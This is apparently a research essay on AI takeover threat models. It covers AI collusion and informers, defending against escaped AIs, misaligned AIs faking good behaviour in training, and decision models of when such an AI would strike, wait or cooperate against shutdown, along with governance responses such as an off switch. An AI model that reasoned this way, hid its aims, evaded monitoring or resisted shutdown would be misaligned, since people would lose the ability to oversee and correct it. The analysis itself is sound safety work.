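Cooperating would be risky for the AIs, because people could reward any AI that reported the plot. If a conspiracy needed ten independent AIs and each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, it would stay secret about 35 per cent of the time. With 50 AIs it would almost never stay secret. But a million copies of one model might all make the same choice, so people who wanted an honest informer would be wise to use models from several developers, trained in different ways.

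AIs on humanity's side could fight back with much the same computers, factories and weapons as an attacker, but they might lose even if they outnumbered the hostile AIs. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that some weapons favour the attacker, that people might not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and that the defenders might lack resources. A plague would favour the attacker, for example, because an AI that values people can't respond by releasing another.

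Lack of trust would be a serious handicap in a fast conflict. If people can't tell which AIs are trustworthy, they will sensibly require all of them to get permission before doing anything drastic, while the attacker can act without it. In an emergency, people might also switch off every AI they can, including those that could have found the escaped one. Byrnes concludes that the only workable answers may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such systems, or relying on friendly AIs that people cannot correct.

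Byrnes's argument seems too pessimistic about threats that defenders can prepare for. Narrower AI tools can help produce respirators, sewage monitoring and repaired software beforehand, and none of these depends on a trusted superintelligence making decisions in a crisis. The argument is stronger once the attacker is far ahead and the defenders have to improvise.

### Time to notice

A takeover that lasts years should be easier to spot than one that lasts days, and Karnofsky expects some warning signs. But he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people may avoid doomed attacks on a government for years, then start fighting very quickly when they see that enough others will join in. AIs could similarly behave well and grow more numerous until they had a real chance of winning.

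*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same difficulty in a single system. A clever misaligned AI could fake good behaviour during training and after release. By the time anyone noticed, it might have copied itself many times and broken into the systems meant to shut it down.

More time therefore helps people catch a misaligned AI only if there is evidence to find. A hidden laboratory leaves traces, but an AI that does its assigned job and hides only what it will do later leaves none. To detect that, people would need to examine the AI itself or test how it behaves when it thinks it could misbehave without being caught.

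### Whether to strike, wait or cooperate

A misaligned system would have to decide when to stop waiting. Let *p* be the chance that a strike succeeds now, and *q* the chance if the system waits until it is stronger. While it waits, there is a chance *d* that people catch or replace it. Victory is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, and *c* is the value to the system of cooperating with people for good. Waiting is then worth (1 − *d*)*q*, because the system has to survive the wait before it can use its better chance. It strikes now only if

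*p* > *c* and *p* > (1 − *d*)*q*.

Success has to include keeping control afterwards. If a disease had a 90 per cent chance of defeating humanity but the AI had only a 10 per cent chance of keeping its computers running, *p* would be 0.09. An AI that still needs human labour to run its computers therefore has a reason to wait, even if it has an excellent weapon.

| *p* | *q* | *d* | *c* | Value of waiting | Choice |
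| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Strike |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 | Cooperate |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Strike, and fail nine times out of ten |

With a 10 per cent chance of winning now and a 60 per cent chance later, the system waits if it has an even chance of escaping notice. If its present chance rises to 95 per cent, perhaps because it has found a killer move, it attacks at once. If people are very likely to catch or replace it, waiting is almost worthless, and it prefers to cooperate as long as it gains something by doing so. In the last row, the system expects to gain almost nothing from cooperating and will probably be replaced soon, so it makes a desperate attempt.

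Closer monitoring can bring an attack forward, but in this calculation it doesn't make a takeover more likely as long as *c* stays the same. A system that was waiting had at least as good a chance by waiting as by striking, so pushing it to strike early can't improve its chance. For example, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the last row cuts the chance of takeover from 30 to 10 per cent. A failed attempt could still kill many people. And if the monitoring came with treatment that lowered *c*, a system that would have cooperated could attack instead.

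### Failed attempts and early warnings

The same calculation suggests that early warnings would mostly come from failed attempts by systems that are about to be replaced, have little to gain from cooperation, or have badly overestimated their chances. A misaligned system that judges its chances accurately and loses little by waiting would give no warning.

Overestimation could be quite common. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is 64 per cent. The true figure could be lower because developers often use similar methods, so their systems might tend to be right or wrong together.

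The absence of an attempt is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. Suppose somebody thinks a system is equally likely to be misaligned or trustworthy, and that a misaligned one would have a 90 per cent chance of making no attempt within a year. After a year without an attempt, the chance that the system is misaligned falls only from 50 per cent to about 47. A test that put the system in a convincing situation where *p* seemed high would be more informative, unless the system recognised the test.

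Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the decision differently. The AI receives a reward *r* at every step, and at each step people may shut it down, with probability *s*. It can also attack, which costs *C* and ends the danger of shutdown. The discount factor γ measures patience, so that a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. Cooperating forever is worth

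*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *s*)),

while attacking immediately is worth

γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50*r* and attacking is worth 99*r* − *C*, so the AI attacks unless *C* is at least about 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ at 0.9, cooperation is worth slightly more than attacking even if *C* is zero, because an impatient AI gives little weight to being shut down much later.

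Saklakov assumes that every attack succeeds, so his model has no failed attempts. If a failed attack instead left the AI with nothing, the patient AI with a free attack would need about a 51 per cent chance of success before attacking was worthwhile. His model also gives the AI no way to grow stronger, which is why it attacks either immediately or never. Allowing *q* to exceed *p* adds a third choice, attacking later, which is the most worrying of the three for anyone who expects a warning.

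He also finds no stable peace if an AI would lose nothing by attacking and both sides know it, because people who foresee the attack will try to shut the AI down first. Goldstein found much the same problem whenever striking first brings a large advantage.

In the revised paper *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by asking what an AI might gain from people. In his basic model, an AI that wants zinc can buy it or steal it. The AI steals if nobody punishes theft, but trades if people can impose a heavy enough penalty. Thompson then removes humanity's advantages from the model one at a time.

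If the AI is too strong to punish, people may still be able to move to a rival AI's territory, in which case excessive theft would reduce its future income. If there are no rivals, a patient AI should still leave people enough to keep them productive. Even an AI with no long-term interest in humanity can't steal goods that nobody has made yet. People could threaten to produce only what they need to live on, and the AI might then do better by paying in advance. According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that cares only about the short term.

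A patient AI is more dangerous in Saklakov's model, because it wants to remove the risk of shutdown, but safer in Thompson's, because it depends on what people produce and wants to keep collecting it. Saklakov's AI gets its reward whether or not there are people, so Thompson's result is much more convincing while AIs need human workers. Once machines reach supremacy in Cotra's sense, human labour adds nothing, and the land and energy that people use might be worth more to the AI than anything they could make. Automation would then both raise *p* and lower *c*.

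A failed attempt would help people only if they acted on the warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster may convince the developers that AI is more dangerous than they thought, but each still loses if a rival finishes first, so the race continues. It may speed up if a developer believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In this model, a warning slows the race only if it leads to rules that change what the developers stand to gain or lose, such as legal liability for the damage or an agreement to share the profits.

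That is a reason to prepare the response before the warning arrives. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. It would include emergency plans for AI companies and governments. An off switch would not shut down copies that an AI had already hidden on other people's computers, but it could stop developers from training the AI's successors while people searched for the copies.
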